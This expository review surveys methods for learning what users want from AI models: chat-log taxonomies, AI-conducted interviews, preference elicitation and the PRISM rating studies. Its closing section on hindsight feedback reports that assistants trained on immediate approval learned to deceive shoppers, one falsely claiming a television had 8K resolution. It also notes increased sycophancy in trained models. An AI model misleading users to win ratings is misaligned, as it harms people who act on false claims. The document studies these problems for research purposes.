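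The team tested the taxonomy on 294 new conversations containing 1,247 user messages. Every message fitted the existing modes and strategies. But the person who labelled the messages had helped design the categories, so it is less clear that other people would apply them in the same way. And because the taxonomy covers only visible actions, it records what people ask for more reliably than what they need.

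### What global categories hide

Broad categories can also hide what people in a particular place use an assistant for. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who agreed to share their complete ChatGPT histories for payment. The researchers first sorted the conversations into OpenAI's 24 categories. They then used software to group similar conversations within each country, without a preset list of topics, which produced 36 to 53 topics per country.

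The second method showed local uses much more clearly. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations. News and current affairs came second in Nigeria, at 7.0%. Earning money online made up nearly 6% in both India and Pakistan, and religious questions were prominent in Nigeria and Pakistan.

OpenAI's categories revealed some of these differences. They include translation and health, and correctly showed Pakistan leading in translation and Brazil in health. But they had no separate category for religious questions or online earning, which were grouped under broader headings such as "practical guidance". Such headings can put someone asking how to fast while ill together with someone asking how to make money from videos, although the two need very different things from an assistant.

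The researchers recruited participants through Clickworker, a website for paid online tasks, which probably inflated the figure for online earning. Recruitment and definitions can greatly affect the results. Work accounted for about a fifth of conversations in the four countries, but for most of the 37,845 conversations in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026). The Australian conversations came from people who used a free chatbot in exchange for sharing their chats, and Ma and colleagues counted academic tasks as work. Adding coursework to the four-country figure raises it to about 40%.

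The Australian conversations often involved local laws, regulators and public services. Local law also matters when a freelancer writes a payment reminder, because what she can threaten depends on where she and the client live.

### What never reaches the log

Users sometimes explain their circumstances at length. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used software to pick out "expressive" conversations, in which people shared feelings or reflections, and one of them read 400 of these in full. Nearly all also contained a request, and the personal details usually made a specific answer possible. A developer can learn much more about users' goals from these conversations than from a bare instruction. But software isn't good at finding them. In a separate check, only 35% of the conversations it labelled as expressive had the same label from a human reader.

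Other people hold back. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work. Those who worried more about privacy used it less often and for fewer kinds of task, particularly if their employer had no policy on AI. The survey can't show that worry caused this, but if it did, logs will underrepresent sensitive work. The translator, for example, might ask for help writing to an ordinary client but not to her most delicate one.

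Researchers can find some harmful exchanges in logs, including ones that users rated highly, but the biggest gap is that logs rarely show what a user did next. If the translator stops typing after the second draft, she may have sent it, given up or picked up the phone. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe a Nigerian user who had paid a large sum to an online seller, heard nothing more, and asked ChatGPT what to do. The log shows the question and the advice, but not whether the user followed it or got the money back.

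## Interviews conducted by language models

An interviewer could ask the translator what she did with the letter and why, which her chat log doesn't show. But interviews take people's time, and developers train reward models on many thousands of judgments. Language models can now ask the questions and base each follow-up on the last answer, so a developer can interview far more users for the same money.

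Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, measured the difference. They asked homeowners about buying windows and doors, and spent about $5,000 on each of three ways of asking:

| Who or what asked | Interviews | Cost per interview | Needs found | Needs found in 24 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model | 139 | $33 | 238 | 112 |
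| Fixed questions on a screen | 154 | $33 | 188 | 76 |
| Professional interviewers | 24 | $163 | 109 | 109 |

The model found about as many needs per interview as the professionals did. Because each of its interviews cost a fifth as much, it could conduct more of them and found more than twice as many needs in total.

The totals are probably too high, because software extracted the needs and decided which were the same. Of the ten most common needs that all three methods found, four are ways of asking for good value, including "affordable", "cost-effective" and "cost-efficient" replacements. An analyst would probably have merged them. Some of the model's lead over the fixed questions may therefore come from people talking longer and expressing the same needs in different words.

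People sounded livelier and more positive when they talked to a person than to a model, but there is little sign that their answers were better. In a comparison of text interviews, *Can AI interview?* (2026) reports that people's answers were equally relevant whether a person or a model asked the questions. Their answers to people were slightly more specific, but the difference could have been due to chance. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) found that repetitive questioning was the most common problem in the model-led interviews that participants rated worst. Participants who disliked a question often complained in a survey afterwards instead of telling the interviewer, so a developer that read only the transcripts could miss these complaints.

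### How Anthropic Interviewer works

*Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a version of Claude that helps researchers plan interviews, conducts them, and helps analyze the results. Researchers give it a research goal, their hypotheses and advice on good interviewing. It drafts a plan with the questions and their order, which the researchers edit. It then interviews each person by text for 10–15 minutes, following the plan but adapting to the answers. Afterwards, a researcher works with it to answer the research questions and find illustrative quotations, while a separate AI tool groups the themes and counts how many people raised each one.

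Anthropic tested a language model as an interviewer on 1,250 people recruited through websites for paid online tasks, all of whom had a main job other than those tasks. They included 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. Nearly 98% rated their satisfaction with the interview at five or more out of seven.

Some of the answers were specific enough to suggest a need. In 79% of the interviews with scientists, the main obstacle to using AI was that they couldn't trust it. One mathematician said checking the output took about as long as doing the work without AI. A developer could write this need as "reduce the time spent checking an answer" and survey other users to find out how many share the problem.

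The interviewer's general instructions leave it to decide when to follow up an answer and when to move on. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, built an interviewer that estimates the value of its next few questions. They define the value of an interview as:

value = α × planned topics covered + γ × new topics covered − β × cost of the questions

Every two turns, the interviewing system simulates several ways the conversation could go and favours the one with the highest expected value. In the main evaluation, covering a new topic added twice as much value as covering a planned one, and three extra questions subtracted as much as a new topic added. In tests on simulated workers, the system covered 98% of the planned topics, compared with 93% for the next best system. In a study of 70 real workers, participants and others in their professions rated its interviews as better and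 more adaptive than those of a rival system.

An interviewer that looks for new topics can also put its own ideas into the participant's answers. In one of the simulated interviews, a lawyer said that AI errors sometimes exposed gaps in their reasoning. The interviewer suggested thinking of AI as a "stress test" and asked how the lawyer designed conversations to get the most insight from it. The simulated lawyer replied, "I treat AI as a deliberate stress test". A real lawyer might have objected, or might have agreed out of politeness. Either way, an analyst would be wrong to count the phrase as the lawyer's own idea.

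### From email to family

In December 2025, Anthropic invited people with personal Claude accounts to take an interview about what they wanted from AI. In one week, 80,508 people from 159 countries took it, in 70 languages. That many half-hour interviews would have cost about $13 million at the professional rates in Deng and colleagues' study.

The interviewer asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" It then asked what achieving this would make possible. Claude assigned each person to the category that best described what they most wanted. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, gives the results:

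| What people most wanted | Share |
|---|---|
| Professional excellence: less routine work, more time for difficult or strategic work | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation: growth, wellbeing or emotional support | 13.7% |
| Life management: help with schedules and mental load | 13.5% |
| Time freedom: more time for family, friends, hobbies or rest | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Societal transformation, such as curing diseases | 9.4% |
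| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% |

Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer followed up by asking what being more productive would make possible, they described a better life outside work. Some who wanted AI to automate their email turned out to want more time with their families. An office worker in Colombia said that AI had let them cook with their mother the previous Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

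This is laddering, the interview technique of repeatedly asking why something matters. Automating email is a feature, finishing work earlier is its consequence, and time with family is the reason it matters. Knowing the reason could change how a developer measures success. An assistant that helps someone write twice as many emails makes them more productive, but they may still get home late. Nearly a fifth of the people interviewed worried about losing time to AI or getting busier as others came to expect more of them. A freelance software engineer in France said his ratio of work to rest hadn't changed at all.

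Researchers who use laddering count how often people make each link, but Anthropic says only that "many" people moved from productivity to something else. A developer therefore can't tell how often a request for help with email is really a wish for time at home. Asking people what a wish would make possible also encourages them to give a more admirable answer than "I'd get through my email". The Colombian worker's answer is more convincing than most because it describes something that had already happened.

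### Who answered and who asked

People who had tried Claude and given up on it were unlikely to see the invitation, and anyone who saw it could ignore it. In *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a later analysis of the same interviews, Anthropic warns that they cover only users with personal accounts and that it inferred details such as occupation from what people happened to mention. Claude's users are probably keener on AI than most people. Claude judged 67% of those interviewed to be positive about AI overall, while a separate Anthropic survey found that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. The questions are too different to compare directly, but a developer shouldn't treat the interviews as a poll of the public.

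Asking customers about a company's own product is also awkward, especially when the product asks the questions. One woman in South Korea described confiding in Claude instead of a friend, and addressed the interviewer as "you", as if it were the same Claude. Someone in her position may soften a complaint. Many people still complained. About 27% worried about unreliable answers, 11% about sycophancy, and 19% said AI had not delivered what they hoped for.

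The questions favoured positive answers. The magic-wand question was worded as if people want AI to do something for them, and Anthropic says that asking about hopes before concerns may have led people to dwell on the positive. The interviewer also asked whether AI had ever "taken a step towards" the person's vision, and 81% said yes. Even a small step would count, so the figure is weak evidence of whether people have what they want.

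Putting each person's hopes in one category also loses information. Someone who wants AI to handle their email so that they can leave work on time could fit under professional excellence, life management or time freedom. Anthropic allowed multiple categories per person for concerns, with an average of 2.3, and could have done the same for hopes.

A model can also misread people. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a model inferred people's values from casual conversations. The researchers showed each person a chart of those inferences and a chart based on a standard questionnaire, without saying which was which. Three-quarters preferred the questionnaire's chart. The model did worst on values that hadn't come up in conversation. A model that interviews from a plan can cover more values, but not all of them in 15 minutes.

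### What people say and what the logs show

In Anthropic's earlier interview study of 1,250 professionals, 65% described AI's main role in their work as *augmentation*, in which the AI works with the user on a task, and 35% described it as *automation*, in which the AI does the task directly. These descriptions differed from Anthropic's analysis of conversations with Claude, in which 47% of tasks were augmentation and 49% were automation.

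Anthropic suggests several explanations. The people interviewed may differ from the people in the logs, or may use other companies' assistants for some tasks. They may describe their habits inaccurately, or see their work with AI as more collaborative than it is. Or they may edit Claude's answers after the conversation ends, which would make their work look more automated in the logs than it is.

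The two sets of figures also differ because one counts people and the other counts tasks. Suppose six users each work with Claude on one task a week, while four users each hand it five tasks a week. Then 60% of users mainly collaborate, but only 23% of the tasks are collaborative. The figures could therefore differ even if everyone answered truthfully.

The gap is therefore a good reason to check interviews against behaviour, but it doesn't show that the interviews are wrong. The translator edited her letter after the chat, so she would be right to say that she wrote it with Claude's help, even though the log contains only Claude's draft. With people's permission, researchers could ask them about particular conversations in their logs to find out which explanation applied. Anthropic said it planned to compare some scientists' interviews with their conversations.

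### Asking questions to predict a user's judgments

In its account of its societal impacts research, Anthropic says it uses findings like these to change Claude's behaviour, evaluations and products. But an assistant can't work out from a broad hope how to answer a particular request. If the translator's greatest wish is more time with her family, she might want a finished letter at once, or she might equally welcome a question that saves her from chasing the same client again next month.

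In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested whether more specific questions would help. They introduced *generative active task elicitation*, in which a model questions a user and a separately prompted model predicts the user's judgments from the answers. They tried it with 388 people on three topics: which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses.

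GPT-4 questioned some people for up to five minutes each. Depending on the group, it asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for the person to judge. Other people wrote a description of their preferences or, for articles only, labelled existing examples. Everyone then judged a new set of cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that they would say yes to each one. An estimate of 80% scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no.

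Predictions were generally better after questioning than with no information about the person, although for email addresses only the made-up examples clearly improved them. Questioning beat people's written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than descriptions on all three subjects, but the study was too small to be sure of this for the moral questions. For articles, questioning also did better than labelled examples, particularly when the questions were open-ended. People usually found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less so.

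Written descriptions seem to have done worse partly because people don't notice what they leave out. People who described their taste in articles rated how fully they had covered it at 5.3 out of 7, but lowered that to 3.9 after judging real articles. Descriptions can also be wrong. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". A translator who writes "always be polite" in her assistant's settings might approve a blunt letter to a client who has ignored three reminders.

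However, like Ellis and Huang's experiment with lotteries, this study tested how well a model could predict people's choices, not whether those choices were good for them.

### Better questions, simulated users

Later work has focused on choosing better questions. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) describes a method that generates many solutions consistent with what the user has said, then asks the question that best narrows them down. For the payment reminder, asking whether she wants to keep the client would divide the possible letters into gentle and firm ones, while asking her job title would change very little. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and Gray, 2026) combines conversation with a statistical model of the user's preferences, which is used to choose the next question. In tests on investment portfolios, the system gave better recommendations after a few questions than the comparison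 methods did.

Other researchers train the model that asks the questions. *TO-GATE* (2025) describes training that penalises ineffective questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), a trained model asks up to ten questions to reconstruct a user's profile. The researchers then compare the reconstructed profile with the real one by counting the words and phrases the two have in common.

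GUIDE and both training methods were tested on simulated users, so the results are hard to apply to people. In the profile study, the simulated user looks up each answer in a written profile and says "No Preference" if it isn't there. The translator has no such profile, and she thought of asking for a deposit only after reading a draft. Li and colleagues had already found that simulated users gave results similar to people's for articles and email addresses, but not for moral questions.

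Software requirements offer a more practical test because researchers can check the interview against a list of them. In *LLMREI* (2025), a model interviewer fully uncovered up to 61% of the requirements in the test scenarios, or 74% including those it partially uncovered.

### Personality and particular decisions

A longer interview doesn't necessarily help a model predict what someone will choose. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The model asked ten questions on subjects such as their values and how they cope with difficulty, then three to five based on their answers. Each person then answered 25 questions about everyday dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers.

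GPT-5 predicted participants' answers correctly 40.0% of the time with the full interview transcript and 39.2% of the time with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants was right 40.7% of the time. Su and colleagues can't rule out a small benefit from the interview, but an improvement of more than about three percentage points is unlikely. Follow-up questions based on people's answers were no more useful than four fixed ones.

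They then had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, look for the cause of the wrong predictions. For 85% of those it checked, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's answer over the alternatives. The interviews did contain information about personality, since the follow-ups raised GPT-5's success at guessing people's Myers-Briggs type from 33% to 54%. But knowing that someone values loyalty isn't enough to predict what they will do when loyalty to a friend conflicts with honesty to an employer. The predictions were about moral dilemmas rather than choices between an assistant's replies, so the result is only indirect evidence about training an assistant.

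Interviews seem to predict people's preferences better when they cover the same kind of choice as the one being predicted. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026) reports that a system predicted people's preferences in images better than human predictors did, after interviewing those people about their taste in images. Deng and colleagues used interviews about windows and doors to predict how the same people would rate advertisements for those products, and the interviews improved predictions only slightly. Predictions were 74.3% accurate with interviews conducted by a language model, 74.2% with fixed-question interviews, and about 73% with demographic details alone. The model's interviews uncovered more needs than the fixed-question ones, but this didn't make the predictions better.

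Adding a person's response to one similar advertisement improved the predictions of their ratings. An assistant might therefore learn more by asking the translator what she changed in her last payment reminder, and why, than by interviewing her for an hour about her values.

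## Whether people's stated priorities match what they rate highly

Surveys and interviews are useful to a developer only if people can say what they want from an assistant. Researchers can test this by asking people for their priorities, having them score answers, and checking whether the scores match the priorities. The best public data for this test come from PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected in late 2023 and described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024).

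The researchers recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through a website for paid online tasks. Each person first filled in a survey, using sliders to show how important it was that an AI model should, for example, produce factual and informative responses. The person was then asked to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. In each one, up to four models answered the person's opening message, and the person rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a hidden score from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the model whose answer scored highest. Afterwards the person rated that answer on the qualities from the survey, said how much each quality had mattered in choosing it, and wrote a comment.

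Kirk and colleagues found that the priorities people stated in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for particular choices. The comparison is difficult partly because most people rated nearly everything as important. The average ratings out of 100 were 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factuality and 87 for good writing. Only one quality, reflecting the person's own values, averaged near the middle, at 54.

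### What earned a higher score

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed the scores that 1,396 of these people gave to 29,347 opening answers. They compared only answers to the same message from the same person, so it didn't matter that some people score generously. They calculated twelve features from the text of each answer. Seven were stand-ins for qualities in the survey. For example, they counted numbers and capitalised words as a sign of information, and phrases such as "be careful" as a sign of safety. The survey hadn't asked about the other five, which included length. They then fitted this model:

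score = conversation average + sum of (weight × feature) + effects of model and screen position + noise

Six of the weights show the pattern:

| Feature | Quality in the survey | Points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" phrases | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Good writing | +1.58 |
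| Caution phrases | Safety | +0.05 |

Length had the largest weight, even though Kirk and colleagues had told the models to write no more than 50 words, partly to stop length from affecting the scores. (The median answer ran to 57.)

As with the Arena votes, people may have been rewarding completeness rather than length. Length mattered more when the person had written a long message or raised a controversial topic, and in both cases a fuller answer may well be better. When people later compared two answers from the same model, the weight on length fell to 1.84. The twelve features, model and screen position together explained only about a quarter of the variation in scores within a conversation, so most of what people were responding to remains unmeasured.

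### Priorities and scores

Chen, Zheng and Zhu then asked whether people who say a quality matters more also reward it more. Since most people had set most of the sliders high, they used relative priorities, meaning how far each quality stood above or below the person's own average. They let the weight on each quality depend on that priority:

person's weight = average weight + γ × person's relative priority

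If γ is zero, a person's priorities don't predict the scores they give. Across the seven text measures, γ averaged 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25. For example, people who ranked safety high didn't clearly give more credit to answers with caution phrases.

The mismatch between people's stated priorities and their ratings could mean that they don't know what they want, but the text measures could equally be at fault. An answer can be factual without containing many numbers, and safe without telling anyone to be careful. The density of numbers and names in an answer had almost no relation to how factual people thought it was, while length had a clearer relation.

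The researchers therefore replaced the text measures with other participants' ratings, averaging how factual, creative, safe and so on those participants had found each of the 21 models' answers. With these profiles, γ averaged 0.93 and was clearly above zero. People who cared relatively more about factuality gave relatively higher scores to models that others found factual. When the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality, such as factuality with creativity, the average γ was −0.06.

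People's priorities were therefore related to their scores, but the link is modest on a 100-point scale. The comparison also isn't quite fair to the text measures. A profile averages many people's opinions, which removes noise, and it describes a model's answers in general rather than the one on the screen. The profiles also overlap heavily, because people who found a model good at one thing tended to find it good at everything. After the researchers removed this general impression of quality, γ fell to 0.29, still clearly above zero. They added this comparison after writing their analysis plan, so it needs repeating on new data.

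### Seeing length and inferring quality

Psychologists use the *lens model* to explain how people use visible cues to judge a quality they can't observe directly. A reader usually can't see whether an answer is accurate, but can see that it is long, has headings and doesn't refuse to help. Cues vary in how well they indicate the quality, and the reader may not notice which ones they are using.

The translator who wants to be paid can't tell whether a letter will work. She sees that reply A is long and warm, and infers that it is thorough and considerate. She could truthfully say in a survey that she values thoroughness and doesn't particularly want long letters, but her votes would still favour longer ones.

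The PRISM results fit this account. People found longer answers more factual and thought they covered more viewpoints, and they found answers with lists more helpful. Nobody checked the facts, so we don't know whether those impressions were right. Length was a reasonable shortcut if longer answers really were more informative. Otherwise, an assistant trained on these scores would pad its answers, and users would still call them informative.

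Asking people for their reasons doesn't solve this. When participants said they chose an answer because it was factual, that reason closely matched how factual they found it but had very little relation to any feature of the text. People can therefore report an impression honestly without saying what caused it.

### Complaints about length

Participants' written comments were more informative. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used word-matching rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers, and found that people who made them scored length differently. Someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would have a weight on length about 6 points lower than someone who never mentioned length, enough to cancel the average preference for longer answers. The link was weaker but still clear when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. Relative priorities from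 the survey added nothing detectable.

The rules flagged requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer answers from 24%. A person who coded a sample by hand judged that the rules caught only about a fifth of the real requests and that about a quarter of the ones they flagged were mistakes. Oddly, a request also had no detectable link with the scores in the conversation it was about. The evidence is good only for length. Comments about formatting suggested the same pattern, but the estimate was too uncertain to rely on.

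People's preferences for length did seem to differ in a lasting way. After adjusting for how widely each person spread their scores, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If those weights are normally distributed, about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers, the same share that Fradkin and colleagues estimated from Arena votes.

### Predicting the next choice

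To see whether such differences could help developers give each person better answers, the researchers predicted which of two answers a person would score higher in a conversation they had held back. A model given no information about the individual was right 65.8% of the time. Adding stated priorities didn't help, and adding age, country and similar details made predictions slightly worse. The most useful personal information, such as comments from other conversations, added 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct prediction in 770. Replacing the general model with a more flexible one, still without personal information, added 1.11 points.

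The likely reason is that half a dozen conversations are too few to estimate a person's tastes reliably. When the researchers split each person's conversations in two and estimated the person's tastes from each half, the two sets of estimates hardly agreed. Their simulations showed that this would happen with so little data even if everyone's tastes were real. The result is therefore a reason to be cautious about short histories, but it doesn't show what an assistant could learn from someone who has used it every day for a year.

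In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) collected more choices from each person, but the choices were about stories and poems. Sixty readers answered a survey about their reading habits, favourite genres and the qualities they look for in a text. Each then chose one passage from each of 100 pairs of short passages. Models trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with a reported accuracy of 75.8%. Methods that used the survey answers, with or without past choices, were right between 50% and 63% of the time.

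The real gap is probably much smaller. Chung and colleagues tested each reader's model after each of ten rounds of training and reported the best result on the test pairs. Each test had only ten pairs, so the best of ten sets of random guesses would be right about 74% of the time on average. Successive rounds produce similar models, so picking the best one must have inflated the scores by less than this, but the effect could still be large. A simpler model, based on a reader's own choices and reported without this selection, was right about 62% of the time. A language model given only the survey answers and some demographic details was right 61% of the time, though some of that accuracy may have come from knowing what readers in general enjoy. On these figures, a few minutes of survey questions predicted a reader's preferences about as well as 90 of their choices did.

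### The same people two years later

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personal information in a more direct way, by training models on it and asking the same people to judge the results. In September 2025 they brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries. Each person talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which:

| Model | Favourite after one answer | Average score compared with the standard model |
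|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings and adapted to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0% | – |
| Given a written description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on ratings clearly helped, and most of the benefit came from the pooled ratings. Adapting the model to the individual added about 1.5 points out of 100. In a hypothetical auction, people would have paid 43 cents a week more for the adapted model than for the standard one, and 33 cents more for the model trained on pooled ratings.

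Models given a written description of the user did worse than those given none. Some descriptions contained only demographic details, while others also summarised what the person had said they wanted and how they had rated past answers. Most of the gap disappeared after the researchers allowed for answer length, so the result is weaker evidence against stated preferences than it first appears. The models with descriptions wrote the shortest opening answers, averaging 262 characters, compared with 306 for the standard model and 355 for the two trained ones. The researchers also used small open models and simple prompts, so a leading assistant might make much better use of the same description.

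Training had side effects. Another language model scored the trained models half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and slightly more than half a point higher for acting like a friend. People gave higher ratings to conversations with either trait, even among conversations of similar length. Specific, tailored answers raised ratings about twice as much as sycophancy did, so people weren't just responding to flattery. Still, when the original participants described in their own words how an AI should behave, common themes were factuality, professionalism, harmlessness and seeming human. Wanting an AI to seem human might include wanting some friendliness, but excessive agreement fits poorly with wanting facts.

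When people were shown the description they wrote in 2023 of what they wanted, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although it is easy to agree with one's own words and nearly half made some edits. Their judgments in the experiment were less consistent. Each person scored and ranked the same four conversations, but the one they scored highest was also the one they ranked first only 69% of the time. Since two judgments made minutes apart agreed no more often than this, a survey can't be expected to match either of them closely.

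### Limited insight

Researchers have long argued about whether people can explain their own choices at all. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that position had affected their choice when asked.

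Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain a choice by naming a plausible cause, so they are right only when the real cause is obvious and sounds sensible. Length could easily be a cause they miss, because "it was 30 words longer" doesn't sound like a reason to prefer an answer, so they might say "it was more informative" instead.

They acknowledged some weaknesses in their experiments. For example, people may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have sounded silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls their review of earlier research selective and argues that participants may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect.

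Newer evidence is more encouraging. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then report how much each attribute had mattered. The correlation between each person's reports and the weights estimated from their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded. People also described their own choices more accurately than outsiders who had seen the same choices, which suggests some insight. Parents choosing schools were less accurate in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*. The average correlation was 0.39, and about 16% of their choices would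 have been different if they had followed their stated weights.

The home and film studies listed the attributes for participants, while PRISM participants had to judge how factual a paragraph of text was by reading it. People may therefore have good insight into how they weigh things they can see and name, but poor insight into how they came to see an answer as factual. That would also explain why a request for shorter answers was a better guide than the importance sliders to how much weight people gave length.

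### Preferences formed by the question

People may also often have no settled preference to report. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews evidence that people partly construct their preferences when someone asks for them. In one experiment, gamblers at a Las Vegas casino considered two bets. The first gave them an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise cost them 24. The second gave them a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise cost them 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average.

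Gamblers chose the two bets about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% put a higher price on the second. Even among people who had just chosen the first bet, 87% priced the second higher. Slovic's explanation is that people focus on the amount of money on offer when setting a price, and on the chance of winning when choosing.

Similarly, asking users how important factuality is in an assistant could make them think about factuality, while showing them four answers side by side makes it obvious which is longest. Their stated priorities and their choices can therefore differ even if both are honest and correct. Preferences formed this way can also fade quickly. Simon (2008) found that people's preferences changed while they made a decision, and that these changes had disappeared a week later, or within 15 minutes in a second experiment. A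 developer who trains on a click may be learning a preference that the user held only while choosing.

### What to ask

Surveys of importance can still be useful. Stated priorities predicted preferences well in Griffin and Hauser's test, where customers judged product descriptions that promised to meet the same needs they had been asked about. A developer can similarly learn from an opportunity survey that users care more about being able to trust an answer than about its style, but not how long the answer should be or which features make people trust it.

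For those decisions, a developer would probably learn more by asking specific questions about something the person has just read or done. "Was anything here longer than you needed?" is easier to answer well than "How important is conciseness?" Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest testing direct questions about length and other visible properties, which nobody had asked the PRISM participants. People seem willing to be asked. In *PRISM-X*, participants rated methods that rely on their explicit answers and judgments at 74 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences without asking.

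Specific complaints are limited by what the person has seen. Someone who has only had long answers will ask for shorter ones, and might ask for more detail after a week of one-line replies. A complaint about length may also be further from the person's goal than a stated priority. The translator can get the shorter letter she asked for and still not be paid, so an interviewer would need to ask why the length bothered her.

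### Which side is closer to the goal

Like Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, most of these studies test how well people's statements predict their ratings or choices, not whether those choices served them well. When Chung and colleagues write that stated preferences had limited use, they mean for predicting which passage a reader would pick.

Suppose the translator says that accuracy matters most but gives the highest score to the longest letter. She may have meant what she said and been swayed by the length. Or she may have said "accuracy" because it is the respectable answer, and the longer letter may suit her client better. Slovic notes of the casino bets that when price and choice disagree, the disagreement doesn't make the choice the true preference. Even if the translator's stated priority and scores agreed, neither might match her goal. She could say that she values warmth, consistently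 score warm letters highly, and still send letters that clients ignore. To find out whether her stated priority or her scores are closer to her goal, a developer needs a third measure that depends on neither, such as whether the client paid.

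## When approval and results diverge

The translator rates the assistant's reply long before the client pays, argues or stops sending her work, which is how she learns whether her letter worked. A *hindsight rating* is one she gives after she knows how acting on the reply turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should train on hindsight ratings, and they test how far these differ from immediate ones.

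### Foresight and hindsight

Someone who rates a reply straight away has to guess what will happen if they act on it. Liang and colleagues call the value they expect the foresight value. In simplified form:

foresight value = sum over possible results x of b(x) × U(x)

Here U(x) is how good a result is for the user, and b(x) is how likely the user thinks it is after talking to the assistant. The hindsight value replaces the user's belief with the real probability, p(x), of each result given what the user goes on to do:

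hindsight value = sum over possible results x of p(x) × U(x)

Suppose the translator assigns 1 to being paid and keeping the client, and 0 to any other outcome, and that reply A has a 50% chance of achieving both. If she judges this correctly, both values are 0.5. If the assistant adds, "Letters like this nearly always work," and she believes it, b might rise to 0.9, and so would the foresight value, although the letter and its chances haven't changed. Training on immediate ratings would reward the added sentence, but training on hindsight ratings wouldn't, because by then the client has either paid or not.

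Waiting for real results takes time, and letting people act on bad advice to collect their ratings may be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the results. One language model simulates the user's decision, a model then predicts what happens, and the evaluator sees the prediction before choosing between two conversations. The prediction can be wrong, but as long as the predicting model doesn't rely on what the assistant said, the assistant can't improve its score by misleading the user.

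### Shopping for a television

The researchers trained small Llama models as shopping assistants. The assistant could see a table of each product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. A larger language model, rather than people, supplied the feedback. In one set of simulations, training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction almost to the maximum, but the benefit to shoppers fell to −0.71 on a scale from −1 to 1. An assistant trained this way told a shopper that the cheapest television had 8K resolution, although its listing didn't specify the resolution.

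They then recruited 200 people to shop in 10 scenarios, half with an assistant trained on immediate feedback and half with one trained on hindsight feedback. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked the assistant about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. They immediately rated their satisfaction. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated their satisfaction again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

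The researchers scored the "true utility" of each decision. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
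| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Users' immediate satisfaction was nearly the same for both assistants, but those who used the first one would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. Their immediate ratings also had no detectable relation to how well they had chosen.

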